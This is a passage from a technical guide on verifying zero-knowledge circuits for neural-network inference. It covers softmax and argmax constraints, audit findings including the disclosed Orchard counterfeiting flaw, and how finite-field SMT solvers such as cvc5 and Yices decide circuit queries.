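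Zero always has two decompositions, because +0 and −0 are equal. This is harmless for ReLU but matters if a later gadget uses the sign alone, for instance to decide whether a score is negative.

### Softmax and argmax

Softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Language models use it to decide how much attention to give each earlier token. Suppose the exponentials are 4 and 6, so the denominator is 10. At a scale of 8, the first weight is 4 · 8 = 32 divided by 10, which gives 3 with remainder 2. The second is 6 · 8 = 48 divided by 10, which gives 4 with remainder 8.

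If no constraint forces the denominator to equal the sum, the prover can use 5 instead of 10, and the weights become 6 and 9. The circuit must also check that the remainder is less than the denominator. Because the denominator changes with every input, a fixed table of allowed remainders isn't enough. If the circuit accepts any remainder up to 15, the prover can claim that 32 divided by 10 is 2 with remainder 12. The circuit should instead check that 10 − 1 − r is not negative, where r is the remainder.

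Denominators also grow with the length of the text. Solberg puts the maximum at 2³⁰ for about a million tokens. Even twice that exceeds Sable's prime, so a simple equation such as "weight times denominator plus remainder" could wrap around.

Argmax picks the largest score, which determines the predicted class or, at temperature 0, the next token. The circuit must check that the winning score m is at least as large as every other score, and that m is the actual score of the claimed winner. Without the second check, a prover can set m to a value larger than every score and name any class as the winner.

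The comparisons themselves may also accept any pair of numbers. In the field with p = 101, the difference 5 − 9 is 97. A seven-bit range check accepts everything from 0 to 127, which covers the whole field, so the circuit accepts 5 as greater than 9. A bug list on Ecosyste.ms records a related fault in the online game Dark Forest. The game's circuit used a comparison gadget that works only for inputs up to a certain number of bits, but never checked the length of the inputs.

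The circuit also needs a rule for ties. If two tokens share the top score of 9, a circuit that only requires the chosen token's score to be at least as large as every other score accepts either one, so the prover can choose between two continuations of the text. If the integer model function always takes the lower-numbered token, the circuit has to enforce that too.

Some designs avoid exact integer arithmetic and accept any layer output that is close to the correct one. Errors can then build up, so a small tolerance at each layer doesn't guarantee a small error in the final answer. For example, if each layer doubles its input and may be off by 1, the error can reach 1,023 after ten layers, and a dishonest prover can choose its direction.

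### How ezkl and zkml place their checks

The two frameworks that Xue and colleagues studied protect the same operations in different ways:

| | ezkl | zkml |
|---|---|---|
| Range checks | One shared service for the whole circuit | A separate check wherever a gadget needs one |
| Rescaling | Splits the value into digits, in base 16,384 by default | Uses a single division gadget |
| Activation tables | Rely on earlier digit checks to bound the input | Check the input range again before each lookup |

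In ezkl, a reviewer can concentrate on one range-check service, but a mistake there would affect every gadget that uses it. An activation also depends on a check elsewhere in the circuit, so the reviewer can't judge the activation gadget alone. zkml has more copies of the check to get right, but if one is missing, another is more likely to enforce the same constraint. Xue and colleagues' tool for removing redundant checks eliminated a median of 40% of the constraints in zkml circuits and 13% in ezkl circuits. These figures indicate how much the checks overlap, but they don't show that either framework is sound.

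Removing redundant constraints can introduce faults. Xue and colleagues describe a circuit that requires x + y = 10, with both x and y between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant, because the equation and the other check imply it. If an engineer tests each one separately and then deletes both, the circuit also accepts x = −5 and y = 15. Anyone who optimises a circuit after an audit therefore has to check the optimised version too.

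### What auditors have found in practice

There is little public evidence about faults in neural-network circuits specifically. Xue and colleagues call circomlib-ml, a machine-learning library for the R1CS circuit language Circom, "toy-level and under-constrained" because its gadgets lack checks needed for soundness, so they added checks to its templates before using them in their experiments. This is a reason not to use the library as it stands, but it does not show how common faults are in more mature tools.

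At least one of those tools, ezkl, has been professionally audited. Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) records the security company's eleven-week review, which covered version 21.0.0 according to the project's home page, Zkonduit's *EZKL*. An undated documentation page, EZKL's *Security*, still describes the software as unaudited. Anyone relying on an ezkl attestation should find out which version produced the circuit and whether the developers fixed any problems the auditors found. They should also check the scale and ranges chosen for the model, since an audit of the compiler doesn't cover those.

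Audits of general-purpose gadgets have found faults in operations that neural networks need. Trail of Bits' *Axiom Halo2 Libraries* (2023) lists 29 issues, three of high severity. One of the three was an under-constrained gadget that turns a position into a list of zeros with a single 1, which circuits can use to select one entry from another list. A medium-severity issue was that an inner product, the sum of products a layer computes for each neuron, could be left unconstrained. Trail of Bits' *A deep dive into Axiom's Halo2 circuits* (2025) also describes how Axiom responded.

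The most detailed breakdown of causes comes from Kolozyan and colleagues, who collected 70 real bugs in Circom circuits from audit reports and public disclosures. The last column below gives a hypothetical counterpart for each cause in a model circuit:

| Root cause | Bugs | What it could look like in a model circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input constraints | 22 | A layer assumes 8-bit weights, but nothing checks them |
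| Wrong translation of logic into constraints | 18 | A division compares the remainder with the wrong limit |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | 10 | A comparison built for 4-bit scores receives larger ones |
| Value assigned but not constrained | 6 | The prover's software computes the softmax denominator, but no equation ties it to the sum |
| Faulty circuit design | 6 | A benchmark circuit leaves out the dataset commitment |
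| Field arithmetic | 4 | An accumulator wraps around |
| Specification implemented wrongly | 3 | The circuit rounds to the nearest integer when the model function rounds down |
| Other programming errors | 1 | A loop skips the last neuron |

Missing input constraints and unsafe reuse account for 32 of the 70 bugs in the collection, and both tend to arise where one gadget relies on another to have checked a value. Model circuits connect thousands of gadgets this way. The collection sorts bugs by cause, not by application, so it cannot be used to estimate how often model circuits have bugs. It also covers only Circom, whereas ezkl and zkml produce circuits for Halo2, a different toolkit. Automatic tools missed more than half of the bugs even when given only the faulty code.

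### The Orchard flaw

The most serious recent case involved a Halo2 circuit in Orchard, the part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that hides who pays whom. The circuit is supposed to stop anyone from spending the same money twice. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) disclosed that a missing constraint had made such double spending possible since May 2022.

Each private coin, or note, has a hidden serial number called a nullifier. Spending the note reveals the nullifier, and the network rejects any nullifier that has already been revealed. The nullifier depends on a secret key, so the circuit must check that the spender uses the right key for the note. It does this by multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by a number derived from the key and comparing the result with the recipient's address.

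The fault was in the multiplication gadget, as the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) explains. The gadget works in a loop. One constraint kept the starting point the same from one round to the next, but none required it to be the note's actual point. An attacker could use a wrong key, work out which starting point would produce the right address, and put that point into the witness. Each wrong key gave a new nullifier, so the attacker could spend the same note repeatedly. An attacker who knew the details of someone else's note could also have stolen it.

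The circuit was missing a copy constraint, like the one that forces the two 50s to be equal in a PLONKish multiplication. The developers had used assign_advice, which writes a value into the witness without constraining it. The fix was to use copy_advice, which also requires the value to equal the original.

Expert reviewers had missed this small mistake for years. Taylor Hornby found it on May 29, 2026, while reviewing the circuit with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, released the day before. With the model's help, Hornby wrote a working exploit and created counterfeit money on a private test network. Zcash's developers blocked Orchard transactions within days and then replaced the circuit. zkSecurity (2026) began a one-week follow-up audit of Orchard and Halo2 on June 8.

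Nobody can tell from the proofs whether an attacker had used the flaw earlier. A forged proof looks like an honest one, because the zero-knowledge property hides the witness in both. Wilcox and colleagues think an earlier attack is unlikely, mainly because so few people could have found the flaw. Zcash doesn't let more money leave the Orchard pool than entered it, which protects the total supply but doesn't reveal counterfeits inside the pool.

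Like Orchard, ezkl and zkml build on Halo2, and the advisory recommends that other projects check every use of assign_advice where a value is supposed to match an existing one. Orchard is a payment circuit, though, so its flaw is not evidence of a fault in any model circuit. Besides missing constraints, an unfinished verifier setup is a danger, and zkSecurity (2025) traced the first two known exploits of live circuits to it.

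A similar flaw in a model circuit would affect every attestation made with it. Fixing the circuit changes the verification key, but the old proofs would still pass under the old key, and an auditor could not tell which were forged. A model attestation also has no equivalent of Zcash's limit on withdrawals. The company would have to prove its benchmark score again with the corrected circuit, which it could do only if it still had the weights, the salt and the test data.

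## Turning the correctness of a circuit into a solver query

To search a circuit for bad witnesses, an engineer has to give the solver a formula that only a bad witness can satisfy. The recipe has three steps:

1. Assert every constraint of the circuit.
2. Assert the negation of the property that the circuit should guarantee.
3. Ask for values that satisfy both.

For example, a gadget might use the constraint b(b − 1) = 0 to force b to be a bit. The property is that b is 0 or 1, so its negation is that b ≠ 0 and b ≠ 1. No element of a prime field satisfies both the constraint and this negation, so a solver should return "unsatisfiable".

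The negation is easy to get wrong when the property has several parts. *Automated Analysis of Halo2 Circuits* (Soureshjani, Hall-Andersen et al., 2023) gives the example of a circuit that splits a number x into two bits, with x = b₀ + 2b₁. Because of a copying mistake, the circuit checks twice that b₁ is a bit and never checks b₀. For x = 3, it therefore accepts b₀ = 3 and b₁ = 0 as well as the correct bits, 1 and 1. The property is that both values are bits, so its negation is that at least one of them isn't. The query printed in the paper instead requires that neither is. Since the circuit does check b₁, that query has no solution, and the faulty circuit would pass.

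### What each verdict means

An "unsatisfiable" result means that every witness the circuit accepts satisfies the property, for any input and any values a dishonest prover writes into the witness. A circuit that accepts nothing also gives this result, so the engineer should first run the solver on the constraints alone to check that they have a solution. Soureshjani and colleagues' tool starts with this check and reports a circuit with no solution as over-constrained.

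When the solver returns "satisfiable", it also returns a counterexample, which anyone can check by substituting the values into the constraints. A valid counterexample is not always a bug, because the engineer may have left out a condition that another part of the circuit enforces. For instance, with p = 101 and quotients up to 12, the rescaling gadget has two witnesses for each of v = 0, 1 and 2. If an earlier gadget guarantees that v is at least 3, no prover can exploit this. The engineer can add that condition to the query, but then someone has to check that the earlier gadget enforces it.

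An "unknown" result or a timeout is not evidence for or against the property, and a longer time limit or a different encoding may still produce a verdict. When Xue and colleagues tested constraints for redundancy, they kept any on which the solver reached no verdict. An auditor should be equally cautious and treat the gadget as unchecked.

### Queries for five properties

In the table, C(x, w, y) stands for the circuit's constraints on the inputs x, the internal values w and the output y. F(x) is the output the specification prescribes, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

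| Property | Query | What "unsatisfiable" establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | C(x, w, y) ∧ C(x, w′, y′) ∧ y ≠ y′ | Each input has at most one output |
| Functional correctness | C(x, w, y) ∧ y ≠ F(x) | Every accepted output is the prescribed one |
| Translation validation | C(x, w, y) ∧ x encodes a ∧ ¬(y encodes P(a)) | The circuit agrees with the program P it was compiled from |
| Entailment | (C without c) ∧ ¬c | Constraint c is redundant |
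| Completeness | x is permitted ∧ ¬C(x, w\*, F(x)), where w\* is what honest software computes | The circuit accepts every honest run |

When checking determinism, the inputs shared by the two copies of the circuit must include the model's weights. Otherwise the solver can assign different weights to each copy and get different outputs. Sharing only the public commitment isn't enough. Different weights with the same digest exist, even though nobody can feasibly find them, so the solver could correctly return "satisfiable". The engineer should require the weights themselves to be equal and rely on cryptography to show that the commitment is binding.

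Soureshjani and colleagues use a version of the determinism query that takes less computation. Their tool finds one valid witness, fixes its public input and searches for a second witness. On circuits that split a number into bits, this took 19 milliseconds for 2 bits and 4.5 seconds for 128. A second witness shows that the circuit is under-constrained, but if none exists, the result covers only that input.

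Translation validation checks a compiled circuit against the source program. For example, a program might compute "a₁ or a₂ or a₃ or a₄". In *Bounded Verification for Finite-Field-Blasting In a Compiler for Zero Knowledge Proofs*, Ozdemir, Wahby and colleagues describe a compact way to compile this. The circuit represents each aᵢ by a bit, adds the four bits to get s, and requires t·s = y and (1 − y)·s = 0, where t is an extra value supplied by the prover. If every aᵢ is false, s is 0 and the first equation gives y = 0. If any is true, s isn't 0 and the second equation forces y = 1. The solver query is for values that satisfy the circuit's equations but make y differ from the program's output. If a compiler dropped the second equation, the solver could return four true inputs with t = 0 and y = 0.

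This validates one compiled circuit at a time. Ozdemir and colleagues instead checked the translation rules of the CirC compiler, so that their results would apply to any program compiled with those rules. They used cvc5 to check each rule separately for soundness and completeness, but only for numbers of up to four bits and operations with up to four arguments. They still found four bugs in the existing compiler, including one that let a prover claim that 2 was less than 1.

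Checking entailment requires neither a program nor a specification. To test whether the rescaling gadget needs its range check on q, the engineer removes the check and asks the solver for a witness with q outside the permitted range. For v = 45, the solver could return q = 43 and r = 4, so the check is necessary. If a later layer limited the same q to between 0 and 9, the solver would return "unsatisfiable" and the engineer could delete the check. To delete several checks, the engineer must remove them all together and ask whether at least one can fail. The engineer can't use entailment to find a constraint that was missing from the start.

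In the completeness query, the solver searches for honest runs that the circuit rejects. For the rescaling gadget with quotients up to 11, it can return v = 96 if v ranges from 0 to 100. If v ranges only from 0 to 95, it returns "unsatisfiable".

### The rescaling gadget in SMT-LIB

SMT-LIB is the common input language for SMT solvers. It had no standard theory of finite fields when Hader and Ozdemir proposed one in 2024, but solvers already accepted extensions for them. In the syntax of cvc5's *Theory Reference*, the determinism query for the gadget with twelve permitted quotients looks like this:

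```
(set-logic QF_FF)
(define-sort F () (_ FiniteField 101))

(define-fun remainder ((x F)) Bool
  (or (= x (as ff0 F)) (= x (as ff1 F)) (= x (as ff2 F))
      (= x (as ff3 F)) (= x (as ff4 F)) (= x (as ff5 F))
      (= x (as ff6 F)) (= x (as ff7 F))))

(define-fun quotient ((x F)) Bool
  (or (remainder x) (= x (as ff8 F)) (= x (as ff9 F))
      (= x (as ff10 F)) (= x (as ff11 F))))

(define-fun gadget ((v F) (q F) (r F)) Bool
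  (and (= v (ff.add (ff.mul (as ff8 F) q) r))
       (quotient q) (remainder r)))

(declare-const v F)
(declare-const q1 F)
(declare-const r1 F)
(declare-const q2 F)
(declare-const r2 F)

(assert (gadget v q1 r1))
(assert (gadget v q2 r2))
(assert (not (= q1 q2)))
(check-sat)
```

The second line sets the prime. The three functions abbreviate the two range checks and the whole gadget, and `(as ff8 F)` is the number 8 as an element of this field. Both copies of the gadget use the same v, and the last assertion requires their quotients to differ.

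The solver should return "unsatisfiable", because twelve quotients are too few for the arithmetic to wrap around. Adding `(= x (as ff12 F))` to the list in `quotient` allows a thirteenth quotient and makes the query satisfiable, for instance with v = 0, q1 = 0, r1 = 0, q2 = 12 and r2 = 5.

Each verdict holds for only one prime. With p = 107, the gadget with thirteen quotients is deterministic, because 13 · 8 = 104 is less than 107. A query in Hader and Ozdemir's theory can't cover all primes at once, so the engineer has to use the real circuit's prime. A smaller prime that makes the query easier can produce faults that the real circuit doesn't have.

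### Deterministic but wrong

Dividing 45 by 8 gives 5.625. If the integer model function rounds to the nearest integer, the correct quotient is 6, but the gadget with twelve quotients always gives 5, so it passes the determinism check. If the function also rounds halves up, the gadget is wrong for half the values from 0 to 95, those with a remainder of 4 or more. A functional correctness query would expose this error with a counterexample such as v = 45 and q = 5.

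One way to repair the gadget is to use v + 4 = 8q + r. For v = 45, this gives 49 = 8 · 6 + 1, so the quotient is 6. Without the repair, every error is in the same direction, so the errors could accumulate in a network that rescales in every layer. If the prover's software also rounds down, an honest prover's proofs pass but describe a different model.

Determinism is still worth checking because a tool can test it without a specification. It also helps establish correctness when combined with completeness. If a circuit accepts the prescribed output for every permitted input and allows only one output per input, it can accept only the prescribed output. The completeness check must take its outputs from the specification, not from software written to match the circuit. In the rounding example, this check would fail at v = 45 because the circuit doesn't accept the prescribed output, 6.

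### Fields, integers or bit-vectors

Constraints are easiest to write in field arithmetic, but specifications are often easiest to write with ordinary integers. The function "divide by 8 and round down" has no direct counterpart in the field theory, which offers arithmetic and equality but no order. Hader and Ozdemir also left out conversions between field elements and other kinds of number. An engineer can instead encode the whole query with integers or with bit-vectors, which are binary numbers of a fixed length:

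| | Field elements | Integers | Bit-vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 8q + r in the field | Written directly | (v − 8q − r) mod 101 = 0 | The same, with enough bits for the intermediate results |
| r is below 8 | Eight alternatives, or three bits | 0 ≤ r < 8 | An unsigned comparison |
| Rounding v/8 down | A table, or a split into bits | Integer division | A shift by three places |

In the integer version, every variable must also lie between 0 and p − 1. Without a lower bound, −5 would pass the test r < 8. Bit-vectors must be wide enough to hold products, and the product of two 254-bit numbers can take up to 508 bits. Hader and Ozdemir report that integer and bit-vector solvers performed poorly on field arithmetic in earlier experiments, which is why cvc5 and Yices gained dedicated field solvers.

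The field encoding can also slow the solver. To test whether a field element x was below 2ᵇ, Ozdemir and colleagues used the product x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − (2ᵇ − 1)), which is zero exactly when x is in the range. The product has 16 factors for four bits and would have 65,536 for 16 bits. The researchers found that this encoding slowed cvc5 on their completeness queries, and that trying every possible value worked better for small numbers.

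### Lookup tables

A solver has no built-in support for a circuit's lookup tables, so Soureshjani and colleagues turn each lookup into a list of alternatives, one per row. For a ReLU table, the list would include "c = −3 and z = 0" and "c = 4 and z = 4". Xue and colleagues used the same method when they encoded entailment queries about neural-network circuits with integers and gave them to cvc5.

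These lists quickly become long. A table for the exclusive-or of two three-bit numbers has 64 rows, and each digit check in ezkl uses a table with 16,384 rows by default. If a table contains every integer in an interval, the engineer can replace the list with two inequalities in integer arithmetic. In field arithmetic, the engineer can replace the 16,384 alternatives with 14 bits and an equation that combines them into the number.

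A table for the exponential function has no such shortcut, but a looser description may be enough. At a scale of 8, the engineer could assert only that inputs from 0 to 10 give outputs from 8 to 28. This allows every pair in that part of the table and many extra pairs. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the property also holds for the real table, but a counterexample may rely on one of the extra pairs.

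### When the weights are secret

The engineer can enter the weights as fixed numbers or leave them as variables for the solver to choose. For example, an engineer might check whether a neuron's weighted sum can reach 101 and wrap around when its three inputs each range from 0 to 7. With weights fixed at 1, 2 and 3, the sum is at most 42, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". If the weights can also range from 0 to 7, the solver can choose weights 7, 7 and 3 and inputs 7, 7 and 1, which give exactly 101.

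Fixed weights make the query easier to solve, because multiplying a variable by a known number is simpler than multiplying two variables. But the result covers only one model. Running the query also requires the weights, so if they are secret, only the owner can run it, and everyone else has to trust the owner's report. In the bank attestations that Uddin and colleagues built, the weights are constants in the circuit, so giving an outside reviewer the constraints would reveal the weights.

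If the weights are variables in the query, an outsider can check the circuit without seeing the model. The result also holds after retraining, provided the architecture and the permitted ranges stay the same. Most importantly, it covers weights that a dishonest company might choose to make a sum wrap around. Xue and colleagues' tool for removing constraints also treats the weights as unknown.

The drawback is that a counterexample may use weights the real model doesn't have. The owner can't dismiss it just by claiming that the real weights are different, but can add a constraint that rules it out. In the example, the circuit could require each neuron's weights to add up to at most 14. The weighted sum would then be at most 7 · 14 = 98, and the solver would return "unsatisfiable" for every set of weights the circuit accepts.

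### From a Noir program to a verdict

NAVe automates the recipe for Noir, a programming language for writing circuits. As *Formally Verifying Noir Zero Knowledge Programs with NAVe* explains, it works in four steps:

1. The programmer adds a line such as `verify_assert(x == 0 | x == 1)` to the program, where the vertical bar means "or".
2. The Noir compiler translates the program into ACIR, an intermediate language for circuits.
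3. NAVe translates the ACIR instructions into SMT-LIB, using either field elements or integers.
4. For each `verify_assert`, NAVe adds the negated condition and runs cvc5. If the query is satisfiable, the programmer gets the counterexample.

The line above passes in a program that requires x(x − 1) = 0. If the programmer deletes the alternative x == 1, NAVe returns x = 1 as a counterexample. The programmer can leave the `verify_assert` line in the program because it adds no constraints to the circuit.

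Noir programs often let the prover's software compute a value outside the circuit, so the circuit only has to check it. In one example, computing a reciprocal inside the circuit takes 379 constraints, while checking that a number times its claimed reciprocal equals 1 takes two. NAVe ignores the outside computation and lets the solver choose any value, as a dishonest prover could. If the programmer forgot the check, a suitable `verify_assert` would expose the mistake.

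A programmer could also use NAVe to check that the rescaling gadget is deterministic. The program would take one v, two quotients and two remainders, assert the gadget's constraints for each quotient-remainder pair, and end with `verify_assert(q1 == q2)`. However, Noir's default prime has 254 bits, so the check would pass whether the gadget allowed twelve quotients or thirteen.

NAVe encodes an array read as a series of implications, such as "if the index is 1, the value is the first element". This leaves the value unconstrained if the index is outside the array. That can cause a false alarm but not a missed fault, because the encoding allows every value the prover could use, as well as some it could not.

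The NAVe evaluation used 50 small test programs, with a limit of 120 seconds per run. It compared the integer encoding with two of cvc5's field solvers. One is the default. The other comes from *Split Gröbner Bases for Satisfiability Modulo Finite Fields* (2024) and targets circuits that split numbers into many bits. (A Gröbner basis is a normal form for a set of polynomials.)

| Method | Programs decided within 120 seconds |
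|---|---|
| Field elements, split solver | 50 of 50 |
| Field elements, default solver | 47 of 50 |
| Integers | 37 of 50 |

The paper concludes that no method was clearly best, because different methods were fastest on different programs, and suggests running all three at once. But most of the speed differences were only a few seconds, and a program with one variable took about as long as one with 969. Reaching a verdict matters more than speed, and the split solver did best on that measure. It was the only method to confirm the property for one program with 32-bit range checks. An independent check of that result would be valuable, since TBTL, the company behind NAVe, later reported in *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* that this solver could wrongly return "unsatisfiable".

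All 50 programs came from Noir's own test suite. Of ACIR's 14 built-in "black box" functions, NAVe so far handles only range checks, so it couldn't verify the whole of a benchmark circuit that used a built-in hash function to hash its weights. An engineer could still check the model's arithmetic separately, with the weights as variables, but would need another way to check that the circuit hashes the same weights it uses in the model.

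## How prime-field solvers reach a verdict, and when they do not

A query about a circuit combines polynomial equations, which express the arithmetic, with alternatives such as "r is 0, or r is 1, or r is 2", which come from range checks and lookup tables. In an SMT solver, a Boolean search engine chooses among the alternatives, and a field-arithmetic module determines whether the resulting equations have a common solution.

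### The loop between search and algebra

Take a small query with p = 101:

- z = 0 or z = 4
- z · w = 1
- w ≠ 76

Ozdemir, Kremer and colleagues (2023), in *Satisfiability Modulo Finite Fields*, describe the loop that cvc5 runs. On this query it could go as follows:

1. The search engine picks z = 0 and passes z = 0, zw = 1 and w ≠ 76 to the field module.
2. The module finds a conflict and returns an explanation, which is a set of conditions that already contradict each other. Here z = 0 and zw = 1 are enough.
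3. The engine records that these two can't both hold. The query requires zw = 1, so the engine switches to z = 4.
4. The module works out that w must be 76, because 4 · 76 = 304 = 1. That contradicts the third condition.
5. No alternatives remain, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

Without the third condition, step 4 would have produced the solution z = 4, w = 76, and the verdict would have been "satisfiable".

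Short explanations can save a lot of time. After step 3, the engine can skip every combination that contains z = 0 and zw = 1, whatever the other variables are. In the 2023 tests, explanations made many soundness queries more than ten times faster. The determinism queries contained no alternatives, so the engine called the field module only once and explanations made no difference.

### Ideals and Gröbner bases

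The field module first rewrites every condition as a polynomial that must equal zero. An equation such as z = 4 becomes z − 4. A field element is nonzero exactly when it has a reciprocal, so the module expresses a disequality such as x ≠ 0 by adding a new variable u and requiring ux − 1 = 0.

The query for the bit constraint, which asks for an x with x(x − 1) = 0, x ≠ 0 and x ≠ 1, then turns into three polynomials:

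- f₁ = x(x − 1)
- f₂ = ux − 1
- f₃ = v(x − 1) − 1

The module can multiply each of f₁, f₂ and f₃ by any polynomial and add the results. The polynomials it can produce this way form the ideal generated by these three. All three are zero at a solution, so every member of the ideal is zero there too. If 1 belongs to the ideal, a solution would make 1 equal to 0, so there is no solution.

Two steps produce 1 here:

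1. u · f₁ − (x − 1) · f₂ = x − 1. In words, x is 0 or 1 and isn't 0, so x − 1 must be zero.
2. v · (x − 1) − f₃ = 1. In words, x − 1 must be zero but has a reciprocal, which is impossible.

Putting the first line into the second gives a single identity:

1 = uv·x(x−1) − v(x−1)·(ux−1) − (v(x−1)−1)

This is a certificate of unsatisfiability. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the right-hand side, where everything except the 1 cancels. Its coefficients are all 1 or −1, so this particular certificate works for every prime.

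Solvers use Gröbner bases to find the multipliers, which is the hard part. A Gröbner basis is a set of polynomials that generates the same ideal but makes membership easy to test. A polynomial belongs to the ideal exactly when dividing it by the basis leaves no remainder. To compute a basis, an algorithm first ranks the possible products of variables, which gives each polynomial a leading term. It then takes two polynomials, multiplies them so that their leading terms match, subtracts one from the other, and simplifies the difference using the polynomials it already has. If the result is not zero, the algorithm adds it to the set. It stops when no pair produces a new polynomial. In the example, u · f₁ and x · f₂ share the leading term ux². Subtracting leaves −ux + x, and adding f₂ simplifies this to x − 1.

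If 1 is in the ideal, the fully simplified basis is just {1}. *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields* gives the basis for this example without f₁ as uv + u − v, vx − v − 1 and ux − 1. This basis contains no constant, as expected, since x = 2 is neither 0 nor 1.

In the worst case, the computation's running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, on the order of d^(2ⁿ) for n variables and polynomials of degree d. For quadratic equations in ten variables, that expression exceeds 10³⁰⁸. Many systems from real circuits are nowhere near the worst case, but some very simple ones are hard to solve, as the designers of cvc5's field solver later found with sums of bits.

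### No solution and no certificate

Some unsatisfiable systems have no certificate of this kind. For example, the equation x² = 2 has no solution modulo 101. Yet 1 is not in the ideal that x² − 2 generates, because every nonzero multiple of x² − 2 has degree at least 2.

The reason is that a certificate proves too much. It would rule out solutions in every larger field that contains the 101 elements, and some of those larger fields do have a square root of 2. (In the same way, −1 has no square root among the real numbers but has one among the complex numbers.)

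The classic remedy is to add the polynomial xᵖ − x, whose roots are exactly the p elements of the field. For p = 101 it works like this:

1. Replacing x² by 2 turns x¹⁰¹ into 2⁵⁰ · x. Since 2⁵⁰ = −1 modulo 101, x¹⁰¹ − x simplifies to −2x.
2. Dividing by −2 shows that x is in the ideal.
3. Then x · x − (x² − 2) = 2 is in the ideal as well, and dividing by 2 gives 1.

With such a polynomial for every variable, the test for 1 detects every unsatisfiable system. But for a 255-bit prime, each of these polynomials has a degree of more than 10⁷⁶. Ordinary division of x^(2ᵇ) − x by x² − x takes 2ᵇ − 1 steps, which no computer can finish for b = 255. Ozdemir and colleagues tested the extra polynomials with primes of only 4 to 12 bits. Even at those sizes, the polynomials slowed cvc5 by a factor of more than 100 on many queries, so the researchers left them out.

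This caused no problems on their benchmarks, because the basis contained 1 whenever a system had no solution. It may cause problems for circuits with elliptic curves. Some curve formulas are safe only because a certain constant has no square root in the field, the same kind of fact as the one about x² = 2.

### The first solver in cvc5

The 2023 solver recovers completeness in a second phase. Given a list of equations and disequalities from the search engine, it proceeds in this order:

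1. Convert everything to polynomials, with an extra variable for each disequality.
2. Compute a Gröbner basis. If it contains 1, return "unsatisfiable" with an explanation.
3. Otherwise, look for a polynomial in the basis that has only one variable. Find its roots and try each in turn, recomputing the basis every time.
4. If there is no such polynomial but the system has only finitely many solutions, even in larger fields, derive a one-variable polynomial and try its roots.
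5. If neither applies, pick a variable and try its possible values one by one.

Step 3 settles x² = 2 immediately. Finding the roots of a single-variable polynomial is fast even for huge primes, and x² − 2 has no roots modulo 101, so the solver has no values to try.

Step 5 often succeeds on the first attempt, even in a field with 2²⁵⁵ elements. In x₁ + x₂ = 0, for example, any value of x₁ leads to a solution. A system that leaves a variable this free usually has many solutions.

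A solver does not always reach a verdict in practice. For example, x² = 2y² with y ≠ 0 has no solution modulo 101, because x/y would be a square root of 2, and 2 has no square root modulo 101. But there are infinitely many solutions across the larger fields that contain this one, so the basis doesn't contain 1, and steps 3 and 4 don't apply. The solver has to try values until it has ruled them all out. This is quick for p = 101 but would not finish in any practical time for a 255-bit prime modulo which 2 has no square root.

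The 2023 benchmarks tested whether three compilers had translated random Boolean formulas correctly. They used a 255-bit prime and limited solvers to 300 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory. cvc5's new field solver decided about twice as many queries as the best alternative, the SMT solver z3 with an integer encoding. On the queries both decided, z3 took six times as long in total. In a separate test with primes of 5 to 60 bits, bit-vector solvers slowed steadily as the prime grew, while the field solver's time hardly changed.

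### Keeping sums and bits apart

That design had a serious weakness with range checks. Even in a week, cvc5 could not prove that a circuit splitting a number into 32 bits is deterministic, although the proof looks trivial. A crawl of public Circom projects on GitHub found that 98% of them split numbers into bits somewhere.

The cause is that computing a Gröbner basis for the sum r = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … together with the bit constraints bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 takes time exponential in the number of bits. The sum alone is already a Gröbner basis, and so are the bit constraints alone.

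The split solver, which joined cvc5 in 2024 and later did best in the NAVe tests, therefore never puts the two in the same basis if it can help it. It has three components:

- The linear basis holds all the linear equations, including the sums of bits.
- The sparse basis holds everything except the sums of bits.
- A separate rule covers bits directly. If two lists of bits have the same sum, and are too short to wrap around, the lists are identical.

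The components exchange simple equations until no new ones appear. Suppose a query contains r = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ and r = c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂, with all six values constrained to be bits, and also requires b₂ ≠ c₂. The sparse basis represents b₂ ≠ c₂ as the polynomial (b₂ − c₂)w − 1. The bit rule yields b₂ − c₂ = 0 and adds it to both bases. In the sparse basis, subtracting (b₂ − c₂)w − 1 from w · (b₂ − c₂) gives 1, so the query is unsatisfiable. The solver never had to compute the joint basis, which is slow to compute.

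The condition on length is essential. Six bits reach only 63, so each value has a single representation modulo 101. Seven bits reach 127, so 0 can be written as either 0000000 or 1100101, which is 101 in binary.

If the exchange doesn't settle the matter, the solver falls back on a search like the one in the first design. It remains complete in principle, and its worst case remains doubly exponential. The developers compared the two designs on 1,140 queries, again with 300 seconds and 8 gigabytes each:

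| Type of query | Queries | First solver decided | Split solver decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism of CirC's translation rules, up to 32 bits | 640 | 191 | 582 |
| Determinism of chains of bit splits | 100 | 13 | 100 |
| Determinism of circomlib gadgets | 100 | 38 | 59 |
| Soundness of CirC's translation rules, up to 4 bits | 100 | 94 | 92 |
| Compiled Boolean programs | 100 | 72 | 70 |
| Random systems over small fields | 100 | 67 | 66 |
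| All | 1,140 | 475 | 969 |

The standard gadget library for Circom is circomlib. The whole gain is in determinism queries and depends on the bit rule. Without that rule, the split solver decided only 344 queries, fewer than its predecessor.

It also made it practical to check the CirC compiler in a different way. The first solver had failed on some direct soundness queries at a width of only 4 bits. The developers instead proved determinism and completeness separately, which together imply soundness. This let them verify 66% more combinations of rule and bit width than the next best strategy, at widths up to 32 bits.

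Division and remainder were still difficult, so rescalings may be hard to check. Dividing by a fixed power of two is easier than dividing by a variable. For example, in v = 8q + r, the bits of r followed by the bits of q are the bits of v, so the bit rule can apply. This shortcut does not work for a softmax, because its denominator is variable.

### Guessing values first

Yices assigns values to variables from the start and does algebra only when an assignment fails, whereas cvc5 does most of its algebra before trying any values. *MCSat-based Finite Field Reasoning in the Yices2 SMT Solver* (Hader, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how Yices tracks the values that are still feasible for each variable. Once a constraint has only one unassigned variable, Yices finds the roots of the resulting polynomial and narrows that variable's feasible set. If the set becomes empty, there is a conflict.

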